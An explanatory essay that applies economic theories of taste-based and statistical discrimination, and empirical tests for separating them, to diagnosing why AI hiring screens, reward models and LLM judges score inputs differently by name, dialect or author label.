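# Taste-Based and Statistical Discrimination as Explanations of What AI Models Favor

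## Prejudice and inference as two explanations of unequal treatment

Taste-based discrimination and statistical discrimination are the two standard explanations in economics for why a decision-maker treats one group worse than another. A decision-maker with a taste for discrimination dislikes the group and will give something up to avoid it. One who discriminates statistically may have no feelings about the group, but cannot observe the quality that matters, such as how well an applicant would do the job, and uses group membership to help guess it. Economists developed both ideas to explain how employers behave. AI models now do some of the same sorting, and their scores sometimes depend on things that seem like they shouldn't matter.

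Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications from 0 to 100. Two résumés are identical except for the names, Claire Olson and Keisha Robinson, and the model gives Olson 65 and Robinson 60. Either of two explanations could account for the five-point gap. Training may have left something in the model that works like a dislike of Robinson's name, or the model may have learned an association, true or false, between names and job performance and scored the résumés accordingly.

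The name is a *marker*, a feature of the input whose effect on the score is in question. The *target* is what the score is supposed to track, here job performance. The résumé is a *signal*, imperfect evidence about the target. The two résumés form a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ only in the marker.

The model in this story is a *hiring screen*, which scores or ranks job applicants. Two other kinds of scoring model raise the same puzzle. A *reward model* learns from comparisons in which someone picks the better of two responses to a request, and training pushes it to give the chosen response the higher score. Developers then use those scores to train another model, which pushes that model to produce whatever the reward model favors. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs, for instance to grade answers or rank competing chatbots. For both,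 the target is usually something like helpfulness or correctness, and the marker might be a dialect, a format or an author label.

Suppose S(x, m) is a model's score for an input with content x and marker m. The model favors marker a over marker b if S(x, a) is higher than S(x, b) on average over many different contents x. A judge that picks winners instead of giving scores favors a if the version with a wins more often than the otherwise identical version with b. A single pair is weak evidence, since some judges score the same text differently on two runs. This definition leaves the cause open, and economic theories of discrimination offer possible explanations.

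### Becker's employer, who pays to avoid a group

Gary Becker put the taste explanation into economic form in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), on a subject economists had written little about before then. *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker's Nobel lecture (1992), describes the basic step as dropping the assumption that employers care only about productivity, that workers ignore whom they work with, and that customers care only about the goods. Becker instead gave each employer, worker and customer a "discrimination coefficient", a number for how much another person's race or sex affects their choices.

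If workers from some group earn a wage w, a prejudiced employer behaves as if they cost w + d, where d is the coefficient. Suppose all workers are equally productive, other workers earn $20 an hour, and d is $3. The employer will hire from the disfavored group only if its members accept $17 or less. At $18, the employer turns down an equally good worker and gives up $2 an hour in savings because of the prejudice.

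In the encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic*, Becker measures the strength of a prejudice by how much income a person will forfeit to satisfy it. He expected objections to such a behavioristic notion of hatred, and answered that a hatred nobody will pay for can't be very strong. This is rather thin as psychology, but one can apply it without knowing what goes on inside the decision-maker, as long as one knows what they pass up.

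The coefficient can also have the opposite sign. The entry *Discrimination, Taste For* uses the word "nepotism" for giving up income to stay close to a group. An LLM judge that gave its own writing extra points, even though that writing was no better, would fit the description of nepotism better than that of prejudice.

In Becker's encyclopedia entry, the pay gap can be close to zero even when the average employer has a strong taste for discrimination, provided the disfavored group is small and enough employers have a weak taste or none. Those employers hire everyone in the group, so nobody has to work for the more prejudiced ones. If the group grows or tolerant employers become scarcer, some members must work for employers with a stronger taste (a larger d), who will hire them only at a lower wage.

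Unequal treatment can result from customers' prejudice even when the employer has none. Becker's lecture gives the example of a customer who would rather not deal with a black car salesman, and Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* points out that an employer who isn't racist can still have such customers. Suppose two salesmen are equally skilled, but one closes ten sales a month and the other closes eight because a few buyers walk away when they see him. An employer who looks only at sales will rank the second salesman lower. That ranking accurately forecasts sales, yet the whole difference comes from the buyers' distaste. The case makes it harder to separate taste from inference, and it matters for any model whose training scores come from people, because those people play roughly the same role as the customers.

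### Phelps's employer, who guesses

The other explanation goes back to a short article by Edmund Phelps, "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism" (1972). In Phelps's model, an employer wants skilled workers and doesn't care what group they come from, but can't observe skill when hiring. The employer knows only each applicant's test score and group.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model in a notation that is easy to work with. The signal is true skill plus random error. If both follow a normal distribution and the error has nothing to do with skill, the best estimate of an applicant's skill is

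estimate = (1 − γ) · (group mean) + γ · (signal)

The group mean is the average skill in the applicant's group. The signal is the applicant's own score. The Greek letter γ (gamma) is the *reliability* of the signal, the share of its variance that comes from real differences in skill and not from error:

γ = Var(skill) / [Var(skill) + Var(error)]

So γ lies between 0 and 1. If skill and error both have a variance of 100, γ is 0.5. If the error variance falls to 25, γ rises to 0.8. A perfect test gives a γ of 1, so the estimate depends only on the applicant's own score, while a worthless test gives a γ of 0, so everybody in a group gets the group's average. Otherwise the estimate falls between the applicant's score and the group mean, because somebody who scores far above average on a noisy test has probably had some luck.

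Now go back to Olson and Robinson. Let the résumé be a signal of 70 with a reliability of 0.5, and let the average skill be 60 in Olson's group and 50 in Robinson's. Then

- Olson: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 70 = 65
- Robinson: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60

The five-point gap therefore arises without any dislike of either group. Now suppose both groups average 60. The best estimate is 65 for both applicants, but an employer with a taste penalty of 5 against Robinson's group will again act on 65 and 60. The two explanations match at any signal, not only at 70, because the taste penalty is fixed and, with equal reliabilities, the statistical gap is always (1 − γ) times the difference in means, here 0.5 × 10 = 5. Plotted against the signal, both give parallel lines five points apart, so decisions of this kind alone can't reveal whether the cause is taste or inference.

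The statistical employer is right on average but tends to underrate Robinson if she is very good. Among people whose true skill is 70, the signal averages 70, so the estimates average 65 for Olson's group and 60 for Robinson's. The formula underrates good people in both groups, and it underrates them more in the group with the lower mean. Aigner and Cain analyze this result but do not call it economic discrimination, because each group as a whole earns in proportion to what it produces. In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Onuchic (2023) separates the question of whether two individuals with the same signal get different treatment from the question of whether two groups with the same distribution of skill get different pay on average. A counterfactual pair of résumés addresses only the question about individuals.

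### When the evidence is better for one group

Two groups with the same average skill can still get different estimates if a test measures skill better in one group than in the other. Phelps had assumed that test scores were more informative about black workers than about white workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college admissions exam, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students. They revised the model so that scores were less informative about black workers.

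Let both groups have a mean of 50, and let the signal have a reliability of 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B.

| Signal | Estimate for A (γ = 0.8) | Estimate for B (γ = 0.5) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 60 | +6 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 34 | 40 | −6 |

At a signal of 70 an applicant from A comes out six points ahead. At a signal of 30 the applicant from B does. The employer trusts a good score less when it comes from B, but trusts a bad score less too, and so gives B's weak candidates some benefit of the doubt. The two lines cross at the mean. A fixed taste penalty cannot produce this reversal. Subtract 5 from every member of B and B trails at every signal. (A taste that varied with the signal could imitate the crossing, though one would want a reason for an employer to dislike a group's best candidates and favor its worst.)

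If everyone is paid their estimate, these gaps cancel out and the two groups receive the same average pay. But hiring usually works by a cutoff, so only high estimates matter. Suppose true skill has a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and an employer hires anyone with an estimate of at least 60. An applicant from A needs a signal of 62.5, which about 13% of A reach. An applicant from B needs a signal of 70, which only about 8% of B reach. Yet 16% of each group has a true skill of 60 or more. Aigner and Cain describe this mechanism and note that it suits college admissions better than the labor market as a whole. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, a survey by Fang and Moro (2010), reports an extreme version due to Cornell and Welch, in which the probability that the better-measured group fills every opening approaches one as the number of candidates per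 opening grows.

Risk aversion has a similar effect. The worse the signal, the more uncertainty remains. With the numbers above, the leftover variance in skill is 20 for an applicant from A and 50 for one from B. An employer who dislikes uncertainty might subtract a tenth of that variance from the applicant's expected skill, or 2 points for A and 5 for B, at every signal value. Risk aversion can therefore turn a difference in reliability into something like a flat penalty on a group. Aigner and Cain built this model but doubted that it explained much. They thought the shortfall in Black workers' pay, perhaps 10 to 30 percent for the same years of schooling, was too large for risk aversion to explain, especially since a big firm can spread such risks over many hires.

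### Where the beliefs come from, and whether they are true

Phelps took the difference between groups as given, but in 1973 Kenneth Arrow asked whether employers' beliefs could create it. In Arrow's model, as Fang and Moro set it out, skilled jobs need skilled workers, and becoming skilled takes an investment that varies from person to person in the same way in both groups. An employer has to spend money on each candidate for a skilled job to find out whether the candidate has the skill. If few people in a group have it, employers spend more for each skilled worker they find, and because they compete with one another, they offer that group a lower wage to make up the difference.

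An invented example shows how employers' beliefs can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100, checking whether a candidate is skilled costs 20, and the unskilled wage is 30. Employers believe that 80% of group A are skilled, so they expect to spend 20 / 0.8 = 25 on checks for each skilled worker they find and can pay that worker 75. They believe that only 40% of group B are skilled, so they expect to spend 20 / 0.4 = 50 and can pay 50. Becoming skilled therefore raises a worker's pay by 45 in A but by only 20 in B. Suppose also that, in each group, 80% of people can acquire the skill for 45 or less and 40% can acquire it for 20 or less. Then 80% of A and 40% of B will acquire it, and the employers' beliefs about both groups will be correct. If employers had instead believed that 80% of B were skilled, 80% of B would have acquired the skill, and that belief would also have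 been correct.

Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury later tightened the argument in a 1993 model, which both surveys cover. In their model, wages are fixed and employers see only a noisy test result, so employers who doubt a group set a higher pass mark for it. This lowers the group's return on acquiring the skill. As in Arrow's account, a belief can be accurate and still help cause the facts it describes.

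Statistical discrimination is *accurate* when it relies on true beliefs about the groups and *inaccurate* when it makes the same inference from false ones. If both groups average 60 but the employer thinks Robinson's group averages 50, Phelps's formula again gives estimates of 65 and 60. A false belief is therefore a third possible cause of the original gap.

Economists long neglected the possibility that employers discriminate because of mistaken beliefs, partly on principle. Aigner and Cain held that a theory built on employers' mistakes is even harder to accept than one built on tastes. A prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction for the money, while a mistaken employer gets nothing and should lose business to competitors with better judgment. They allowed one exception, which was that mistaken pay could survive if all current and potential employers made the same error. That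 is less far-fetched if many employers rely on the same screening model. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed the empirical literature from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of papers considered inaccurate beliefs. Such beliefs do seem to occur in practice. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, cite evidence that users of the question-and-answer site StackExchange misjudge the abilities of women and men.

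### Why economists care which it is

In theory, competition affects prejudice and inference differently. Becker's prejudiced employer passes up good, cheap workers, so an unprejudiced rival can hire them and earn more. Onuchic reports Arrow's later objection that the theory therefore predicts that unprejudiced firms will take over the market and the pay gap will disappear. Becker did not think competition would fully eliminate the gap. In the lecture, he says the outcome depends on how tastes vary among potential employers and on how firms produce, and that prejudiced employees and customers matter far more in practice. Firms profit by catering to prejudiced customers, so competition does not drive out that prejudice unless there are enough efficient segregated firms to serve a separate market.

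Slow job search also weakens competition. In a 1995 model by Dan Black that Onuchic describes, some employers refuse to hire black workers, so those workers gain less from turning down an offer and looking further. They will therefore accept lower wages, and so even unprejudiced employers offer them less.

Competition can't remove prejudice that costs employers nothing, either. According to Becker's encyclopedia entry, if a minimum wage or an equal-pay rule keeps the disfavored group's wage from falling, an employer loses nothing by turning away members of that group, and discrimination causes unemployment instead of low pay.

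Competition does not penalize accurate statistical discrimination in this way, because an employer who ignores a true difference in means or reliability makes worse guesses than a rival who uses it. Arrow's circle is stable for a related reason. A single employer who decides to think well of group B will still find that 40% of its members are skilled, as everyone else believed.

Fang and Moro's survey shows that whether prejudice is wasteful and inference efficient depends on the model. In the simplest version of Phelps, everybody has a job and produces the same amount whatever the employer believes, so a ban on using group membership moves money between groups without changing total output. If there is a second kind of job, a wrong guess can put a person in the wrong one, and a ban lowers output. If workers can choose how much to train, as in Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz's 1983 model,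 a ban can raise efficiency, because the group with the noisier signal had been training too little. In Coate and Loury's model the discriminatory outcome is plainly bad, and both the firms and the workers in the disfavored group would do better if they could reach the optimistic belief together. Taste-based discrimination is not clearly wasteful if the employer's satisfaction counts as a benefit. Few people will want to count it, and with a hiring screen it's hard to say whose satisfaction it would be.

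The causes also need different remedies, which is a large part of why Bohren and colleagues (2020), in a later draft, call the distinction valuable for policy. If the company used a much better test, raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.9, the effect on the five-point gap between Olson and Robinson would depend on its cause. The gap would shrink to one point if it came from a ten-point difference in group means, real or imagined, but would stay at five points if it came from a taste.

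## Why the same decisions fit both explanations, and the tests that separate them

A taste, a true belief and a false belief can all produce the scores of 65 and 60, so the company can't tell from the scores whether a better test would help. Economists call this an identification problem. More data of the same kind won't solve it, because all three causes will fit that data equally well. Bohren and colleagues worked out how bad the problem becomes when employers' beliefs may be false, and what other data would solve it.

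### Many mixtures of taste and belief, one set of decisions

In their model, an employer estimates each applicant's productivity with Phelps's formula and hires anyone whose estimate reaches a threshold, u. A prejudiced employer sets a higher u for one group. Beliefs enter through the group mean μ and the reliability γ, and the employer may be wrong about either. Solving Phelps's formula for the signal gives the lowest signal at which the employer will hire:

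cutoff = [u − (1 − γ) · μ] / γ

Suppose the employer requires an estimate of 65 from Olson's group, believes that it averages 60, and takes the résumé's reliability to be 0.5. The cutoff for that group is then 70. Suppose also that Robinson's group turns out to need a signal of 80. Any of these employers would behave that way:

| Believed mean of Robinson's group | Estimate required of her group | Signal her group needs | Source of the gap |
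|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 80 | Taste alone |
| 55 | 67.5 | 80 | Some of each |
| 50 | 65 | 80 | Belief alone |
| 45 | 62.5 | 80 | A harsh belief, softened by a preference for the group |

On a graph of the required estimate against the believed mean, the four employers lie on a straight line, along with infinitely many other possible employers. All employers on the line make the same decision about any given applicant. Bohren and colleagues call such a line an *isodiscrimination curve*, by analogy with the indifference curve, which joins bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally.

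Beliefs about reliability could also explain the same decisions. An employer who thinks both groups average 60, and requires 65 from both, will also demand a signal of 80 from Robinson's group if he thinks its résumés have a reliability of only 0.25. Scores on a scale would reveal this difference in reliability, but they still couldn't distinguish a taste from a lower believed mean.

In the 2021 draft of a paper published in a journal in 2025, Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers. Of these, 49 ran a test meant to tell taste-based from statistical discrimination, but only 11 discussed whether the beliefs might be false, and only 7 examined that possibility. Bohren and colleagues argue that false beliefs are a reasonable alternative explanation in nearly all of the cases.

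### Correspondence audits

The clearest way to show that a marker such as a name matters is a correspondence audit, in which researchers send employers pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the name and compare how often each name gets a callback. The best-known example is Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 résumé study. Because the researchers assign the names, no other difference between applicants can explain a gap in callbacks. The researchers also don't need to know how anyone would have performed in the job.

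An audit with enough variety in its résumés can locate the cutoff for each group, and therefore the isodiscrimination curve. With only a few kinds of résumé, it gives bounds. If the cutoffs differ, the employer isn't treating the groups equally. But the audit doesn't show which point on the curve describes the employer, so taste, true belief and false belief all remain possible explanations.

The size of the gap also depends on which résumés the researchers send. With cutoffs of 70 and 80, an audit that used only résumés with a signal of 75 would show the employer calling everyone in Olson's group and nobody in Robinson's. An audit that used only 65s or only 85s would show no discrimination. Escudé and colleagues point out that the choice of résumés may also determine whether extra information appears to narrow the gap or widen it.

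### Outcome tests and the trouble with averages

Becker proposed looking at what happens after the decision. If a bank holds black applicants to a higher standard, the black borrowers it accepts should repay more often than the white ones. An *outcome test* makes this comparison. The researcher needs the decisions and the later results for the people selected, but not everything the bank knew about them. By contrast, comparing acceptance rates, which *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) calls a benchmark test, can mislead whenever the researcher lacks a relevant fact that the bank had.

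Becker's reasoning applies to the last person accepted from each group, but the data usually give an average over everyone accepted, and those averages can differ between groups even under a single threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give a simple example in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Police search any driver who is at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband. White drivers come in two easily distinguished types, with a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying it, while for black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers search only the riskier type in each group, so they find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers. They apply the same 10% threshold to everyone, but the lower figure makes it look as if they search black drivers on weaker grounds. This problem, called *infra-marginality*, arises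 because the averages include people well above the threshold.

Infra-marginality can even reverse the conclusion about which group officers treat more harshly. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. Search thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers would produce these figures, making officers harder on red drivers. But if risk varies more among blue drivers, thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue would produce the same figures, with officers harder on blue drivers.

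Several methods partly correct the outcome test. Simoiu and colleagues estimate the thresholds and the distribution of risk together. Using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that infra-marginality does make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice. Gaebler and Goel (Goel worked on both papers) note that this method is sensitive to the exact form of the statistical model, and they propose a simpler rule for loans. Under their rule, a bank counts as discriminating against a group only if it both accepts the group less often and sees the group's borrowers repay more often.

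The rule works because, under a single threshold, the group with better risks would normally have both a higher acceptance rate and a higher repayment rate. A group with a lower acceptance rate but a higher repayment rate has therefore probably faced a higher threshold. This pattern holds if the share of applicants who belong to one of the groups steadily rises or steadily falls as the predicted chance of repayment rises. Gaebler and Goel found that this condition was roughly true in data on lending, law school, bail and policing, but it can fail if risk is much more spread out in one group. In an example they construct, a bank applies a 50% threshold to everyone. It accepts 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay. Their rule would wrongly indicate discrimination in this case. When applied to 2.8 million police stops in California, the rule indicated widespread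 discrimination in searches of black and Hispanic people.

### What an outcome test misses when beliefs are false

A more direct fix is to compare only people at the margin, which researchers can sometimes do when courts randomly assign defendants to strict or lenient judges. But *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) shows that even a perfect comparison at the margin generally can't distinguish a taste from a false belief.

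The cutoffs of 70 and 80 show why. Suppose both groups truly average 60. Applicants from Olson's group who barely qualify have a signal of 70 and an average skill of 65. Those who barely qualify from Robinson's group have a signal of 80 and an average skill of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70. The test correctly detects a double standard, since Robinson's group has to be five points better. But a prejudiced employer who knowingly requires a skill of 70 from that group would produce this result, and so would an unprejudiced employer who wrongly thinks the group averages 50 and therefore estimates the same applicants' skill at 65. In Hull's algebra, a taste penalty of t has the same effect as underestimating the group mean by t / (1 − γ), here 5 / 0.5 = 10.

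If Robinson's group really does average 50, its marginal hires have an average skill of 65, the same as Olson's, and the test detects no prejudice. That result is correct for an unprejudiced employer who knows the true average, but wrong for one who thinks the group averages 60 and still demands 70 from it, because overestimating the group hides the employer's prejudice.

A gap at the margin rules out accurate statistical discrimination, but it could come from either taste or false beliefs. If there is no gap, we can conclude that the employer has no taste for discrimination only if the employer's beliefs are true. Bohren and colleagues show more generally that a researcher who assumes beliefs are true will overstate taste if false beliefs increase discrimination, and understate it if they reduce discrimination.

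Hull does find one way richer data can count against taste as the explanation. A prejudiced but well-informed judge still ranks defendants correctly by risk within each race, so within each race the true risk should rise steadily from the defendants the judge is most willing to release to those least likely to be released. If it doesn't, taste alone can't explain the decisions.

By design, outcome tests also do not detect accurate statistical discrimination. A judge who used race only as an accurate predictor would pass an outcome test but might still be breaking American anti-discrimination law. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) attribute about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City to racial discrimination, and find evidence that this discrimination comes from both bias and statistical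 discrimination.

### Asking employers what they believe

One way to learn an employer's beliefs is to ask. Given the cutoffs and the employer's beliefs about each group's mean, spread and reliability, the formula above yields the thresholds, and any difference between them is taste. An employer who needs a signal of 80 from Robinson's group and thinks that group averages 50 must have a threshold of 65, the same as for Olson's group. An employer who thinks it averages 60 must have a threshold of 70. Whether the beliefs are true is a separate question that requires outcome data. People may also not admit what they believe, and few can say much about a group's spread.

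Bohren and colleagues tried this approach in a hiring experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They first paid 589 workers, 392 in the United States and 197 in India, to answer 50 multiple-choice math questions. Another 577 people then acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles and stated the most they would pay for each worker, from 0 to 50 cents. The profiles gave the worker's age, gender and country, along with trivia such as a favorite movie, but nothing about performance. Employers did know that workers had answered 36.95 questions correctly on average.

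The payment rule gave employers a reason to be truthful. The experimenters picked one of the profiles and drew a random number from 0 to 50. If the employer's offer was at least as high as the random number, the employer paid the worker that random number in cents and received one cent for each correct answer. An employer who cared only about money and did not mind risk should therefore offer, in cents, exactly the score they expected, which puts wages and scores on the same scale.

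After making their offers, the employers guessed each group's average score. A positive number in the table favors the group named first.

| Groups compared | Gap in wage offers | True gap in scores | Gap that employers believed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians and Americans | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |
| Men and women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |
| Aged 33 or under and over 33 | +0.54 | +0.37 | +1.84 |

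Employers offered Indians 32.85 cents on average and Americans 30.71, even though the Americans had scored slightly higher (37.01 against 36.36, a difference small enough to be chance). An outcome test would add the wage gap to the score gap and indicate a taste against Americans worth 2.14 + 0.65 = 2.79 points. But employers believed the Indians had scored 2.72 points higher, and this mistake more than accounts for the wage gap. The remaining 0.58 points (2.72 − 2.14) suggest, if anything, a slight taste against Indians.

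Men received average offers of 31.90 cents and women 30.85. The true gap in scores was about three times as large as the wage gap, so an outcome test would show a taste against men worth 2.27 points. Using the employers' own beliefs about the gap instead reduces that to 0.84 points. For age, the wage gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and an outcome test would show almost no taste. But using the employers' beliefs gives an apparent taste against younger workers worth 1.30 points.

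In all three comparisons, the wage gap is smaller than the gap employers believed in. The same pattern would appear if employers only partly acted on their beliefs, so these remainders are not good evidence of dislike of Indians, men and the young. Bohren and colleagues see signs of risk aversion in the answers, since employers guessed too low for every group. They also suggest that some employers may have wanted to pay people similarly out of fairness, which would be a preference but not a prejudice against men.

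Employers might also have made up beliefs to justify offers they had already made. To check, the experimenters offered half of them up to $5 for an accurate guess. Their answers were nearly the same as the other half's, so the stated beliefs were probably sincere.

Bohren and colleagues also describe an alternative by Coffman, Exley and Niederle that avoids subtracting beliefs from wages. Evaluators judge the same groups under different labels, either gender or something neutral such as month of birth. Performance is identical under both labels, so if evaluators treat the groups differently when the label is gender, the difference is due to taste. This takes a controlled laboratory setting, because ordinary employers can usually tell which workers are women.

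### Telling employers the true averages

A sincere false belief can still come from dislike. Somebody who dislikes Americans may be quick to believe that they are bad at math. To tell dislike apart from simple misinformation, Bohren and colleagues propose giving employers the true group averages. Employers who were only misinformed should change their decisions, while those whose beliefs come from dislike probably won't.

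In the experiment, employers saw the true averages for all six groups, including 37.14 for Americans, 36.58 for Indians, 38.32 for men and 35.28 for women, and then made offers for ten more workers. The Indians' advantage fell from 2.14 cents to 1.07. The men's advantage grew from 1.05 cents to about 1.69, because employers had underestimated how much better the men did. The change for gender is statistically weaker, but it becomes clearer after adjusting for the workers' other traits and for differences between employers. Correcting false beliefs makes treatment more equal only if those beliefs had exaggerated the difference between groups.

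Bohren and colleagues conclude that false beliefs drove most of the original discrimination. The change in offers supports this conclusion, but they did not measure beliefs again, and some employers may have adjusted their offers because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Indians also kept an advantage of about one cent that their scores did not justify, which could reflect a taste or reluctance to give up an old belief.

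Outside an experiment, the true averages may be hard to find. Bohren and colleagues cite evidence that police officers are more likely to reduce the speed they record for white drivers than for minority drivers, and that minority baseball pitchers who expect unfair umpires change how they pitch, which worsens their statistics. Averages from such data already reflect the effects of discrimination, so an employer who adopts them replaces one false belief with another that looks better supported. Even accurate averages can backfire by drawing attention to a difference the employer had not been considering.

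### Adding independent signals

A researcher who can't ask about beliefs may still be able to vary how much evidence the decision-maker sees. Better evidence, as with the company's improved test, should shrink a gap that comes from beliefs but not one that comes from taste. If an employer averages n signals whose errors are independent, the reliability of that average is

γₙ = n · Var(skill) / [n · Var(skill) + Var(error)]

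When skill and error have equal variances, this is n / (n + 1). The gap between Olson and Robinson then changes as follows:

| Number of signals | Reliability | Gap from a believed 10-point difference in means | Gap from a taste penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5 |

The method also works when both kinds of discrimination are present. With n signals, the total gap is the taste penalty plus 1/(n + 1) of the believed difference in means. If the gap is 5 with one signal and 2.6 with nine, the taste penalty must be 2 and the believed difference 6.

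For hiring decisions, Bohren and colleagues derive a similar formula from the cutoffs. With one signal and then nine, it comes to

u = (9 × cutoff with nine signals − cutoff with one signal) / 8

Suppose Robinson's group needs an 80 on a single signal, and the employer's threshold for Olson's group is 65. If Robinson's group needs an average of 71.1 over nine signals, its threshold is 70, so the employer has a taste against it. If it needs an average of 66.7, its threshold is also 65. Neither result shows whether the employer's beliefs are true, because a mistaken belief about the group's average loses weight at the same rate as a correct one when signals are added. The test also may not separate beliefs about the group's mean from beliefs about how reliable its signals are.

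The extra signals must be of the same kind, such as more reviews from more customers. If researchers add a test score to an educational record, the employer may trust test scores more for one group than for the other, which would make the calculation invalid. The signals' errors must also be independent. If nine people read the same résumé, anything misleading in it affects all nine of their judgments. In the extreme case where all nine signals share the same error, reliability stays at 0.5 and the gap stays at 5, so discrimination based on beliefs looks the same as discrimination based on taste.

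Online reviews come fairly close to the ideal experiment. In *Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?*, Laouénan and Rathelot (2022) studied Airbnb, where hosts from ethnic minorities charged 3.2% less than other hosts for comparable listings in the same neighborhood. Guests know less about a new listing than about one with many ratings, so a gap that comes from inference should shrink as ratings accumulate. They estimate that the gap would vanish if guests could observe everything about a listing's quality, which would mean that none of it comes from taste. They attribute about three-quarters of the gap, 2.5 percentage points, to false beliefs about the average quality of minority hosts' listings. The conclusion depends on the ratings being fair, since guests who dislike a host's ethnicity can also leave worse ratings.

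Escudé and colleagues show that more information can widen a gap that comes from beliefs if employers also use the information to decide who does which job. In one of their examples, half of each group is skilled, but firms believe that three-quarters of group I and only one-quarter of group J are. An ordinary job yields 1 with a skilled worker and 0 with an unskilled one, while a demanding job yields 4 or −4. Firms pay workers what they expect them to produce. The gap in average pay is 1.50 when a test identifies skill correctly 70% of the time, and about 1.58 when it does so 80% of the time. With either test, firms put group I workers who pass in the demanding job and group J workers who pass in the ordinary one, and greater confidence in a worker's skill raises pay much more in the demanding job. A researcher who saw only that the gap had failed to shrink might wrongly blame taste.

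A track record can also help separate false beliefs from true ones. Onuchic describes the experiment behind the StackExchange evidence, in which Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg posted under accounts that varied in gender and past evaluations. With no history, posts from women's accounts received worse evaluations than posts from men's. After a run of good evaluations, the women's posts received better evaluations than the men's. In the researchers' model, this reversal can't happen if everyone's beliefs are true, but it can if some evaluators underrate women and others know it. Those who know will be more impressed by a woman whose past ratings were good even though some evaluators underrate women.

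Reversals are weaker evidence of false beliefs when people can invest in their skills along the way. In a 2007 model by Roland Fryer, an employer with true beliefs sets a higher bar for one group at hiring and then favors its members for promotion, because those who cleared the bar are likely to find it easier to keep improving.

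## What a taste or a belief could mean in a trained model

Economists' tests assume a decision-maker with two separate parts, a belief about each group and a standard that each group has to meet. A scoring model outputs one number, and nobody can see such a division in it. Suppose the company's hiring screen works like this:

- Olson's group: score = 0.5 × signal + 30
- Robinson's group: score = 0.5 × signal + 25

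A signal of 70 gives 65 and 60, as before. The formula doesn't show whether the 25 is half of a believed group mean of 50, or 30 (half of a believed mean of 60) minus a penalty of 5. A real network doesn't even have a single number like the 25, because the name affects the score through many weights, which training adjusted only because doing so reduced the model's errors. "Taste" and "belief" therefore need definitions that somebody could check.

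### Three criteria for an inference

Three criteria can support calling a marker's effect an inference:

1. *Fading.* The effect shrinks toward zero as evidence about the target becomes complete.
2. *Matching.* The size of the effect equals the marker's real predictive value in a stated population.
3. *Mediation.* Inside the network, the marker changes an estimate of quality, and that estimate changes the score.

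Fading follows from Phelps's formula, which puts no weight on the group mean when the signal is perfect. It is easiest to test when the target is a plain fact. If an LLM judge is given the correct answer to a math problem and two solutions that reach it by the same steps, an author label adds no information about correctness. A judge that still prefers one label has something like a taste. For a hiring screen, the closest thing to complete evidence is a long record of performance in the same job.

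A model that ignores the new evidence will show a constant gap whatever the cause, so the tester must first check that the score changes with that evidence. Even when it does, a gap that comes from a belief may grow as evidence of one kind accumulates. Bohren and colleagues mention an employer who thinks one group's signals are all inflated by a fixed amount. Suppose the screen treats Robinson's résumé as overstated by 5 points but assumes that both groups average 60. The gap is 2.5 points with one signal and 4.5 with nine, because the screen now relies more on the evidence it discounts. Only direct evidence of how well Robinson does the job would remove the gap.

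To check matching, a tester needs data on the target to measure how much the forecast should differ between the groups for people with the same résumé signal. If the groups really average 60 and 50 and the signal's reliability is 0.5, the forecasts should differ by five points, so a five-point gap matches. An eight-point gap is three points too large, and the excess could come from a taste or from an exaggerated belief. Matching therefore tests whether the penalty is accurate more than whether it came from inference. A penalty can also be the right size by luck, though this is less likely if the sizes match across many markers and jobs.

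Whether a belief about a group is accurate depends on the population it describes, so the population has to be stated. Bohren and colleagues point out that an employer may know the true average for everyone in a group and still be wrong about those who apply, if the group's applicants are unusually strong. If Robinson's group averages 50 in the whole country but 60 among the company's applicants, the five-point gap that is accurate for the country is false for the company. This is a particular problem for language models, since nobody chose their training text to represent the applicants for any one job.

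Mediation requires access to the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for an internal estimate of a user's expertise in three small open-weight models. Fuentes and Mueller averaged the activations for sentences typical of an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for sentences typical of a beginner. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and the expertise estimate for a new text is how far its activations lie along that direction.

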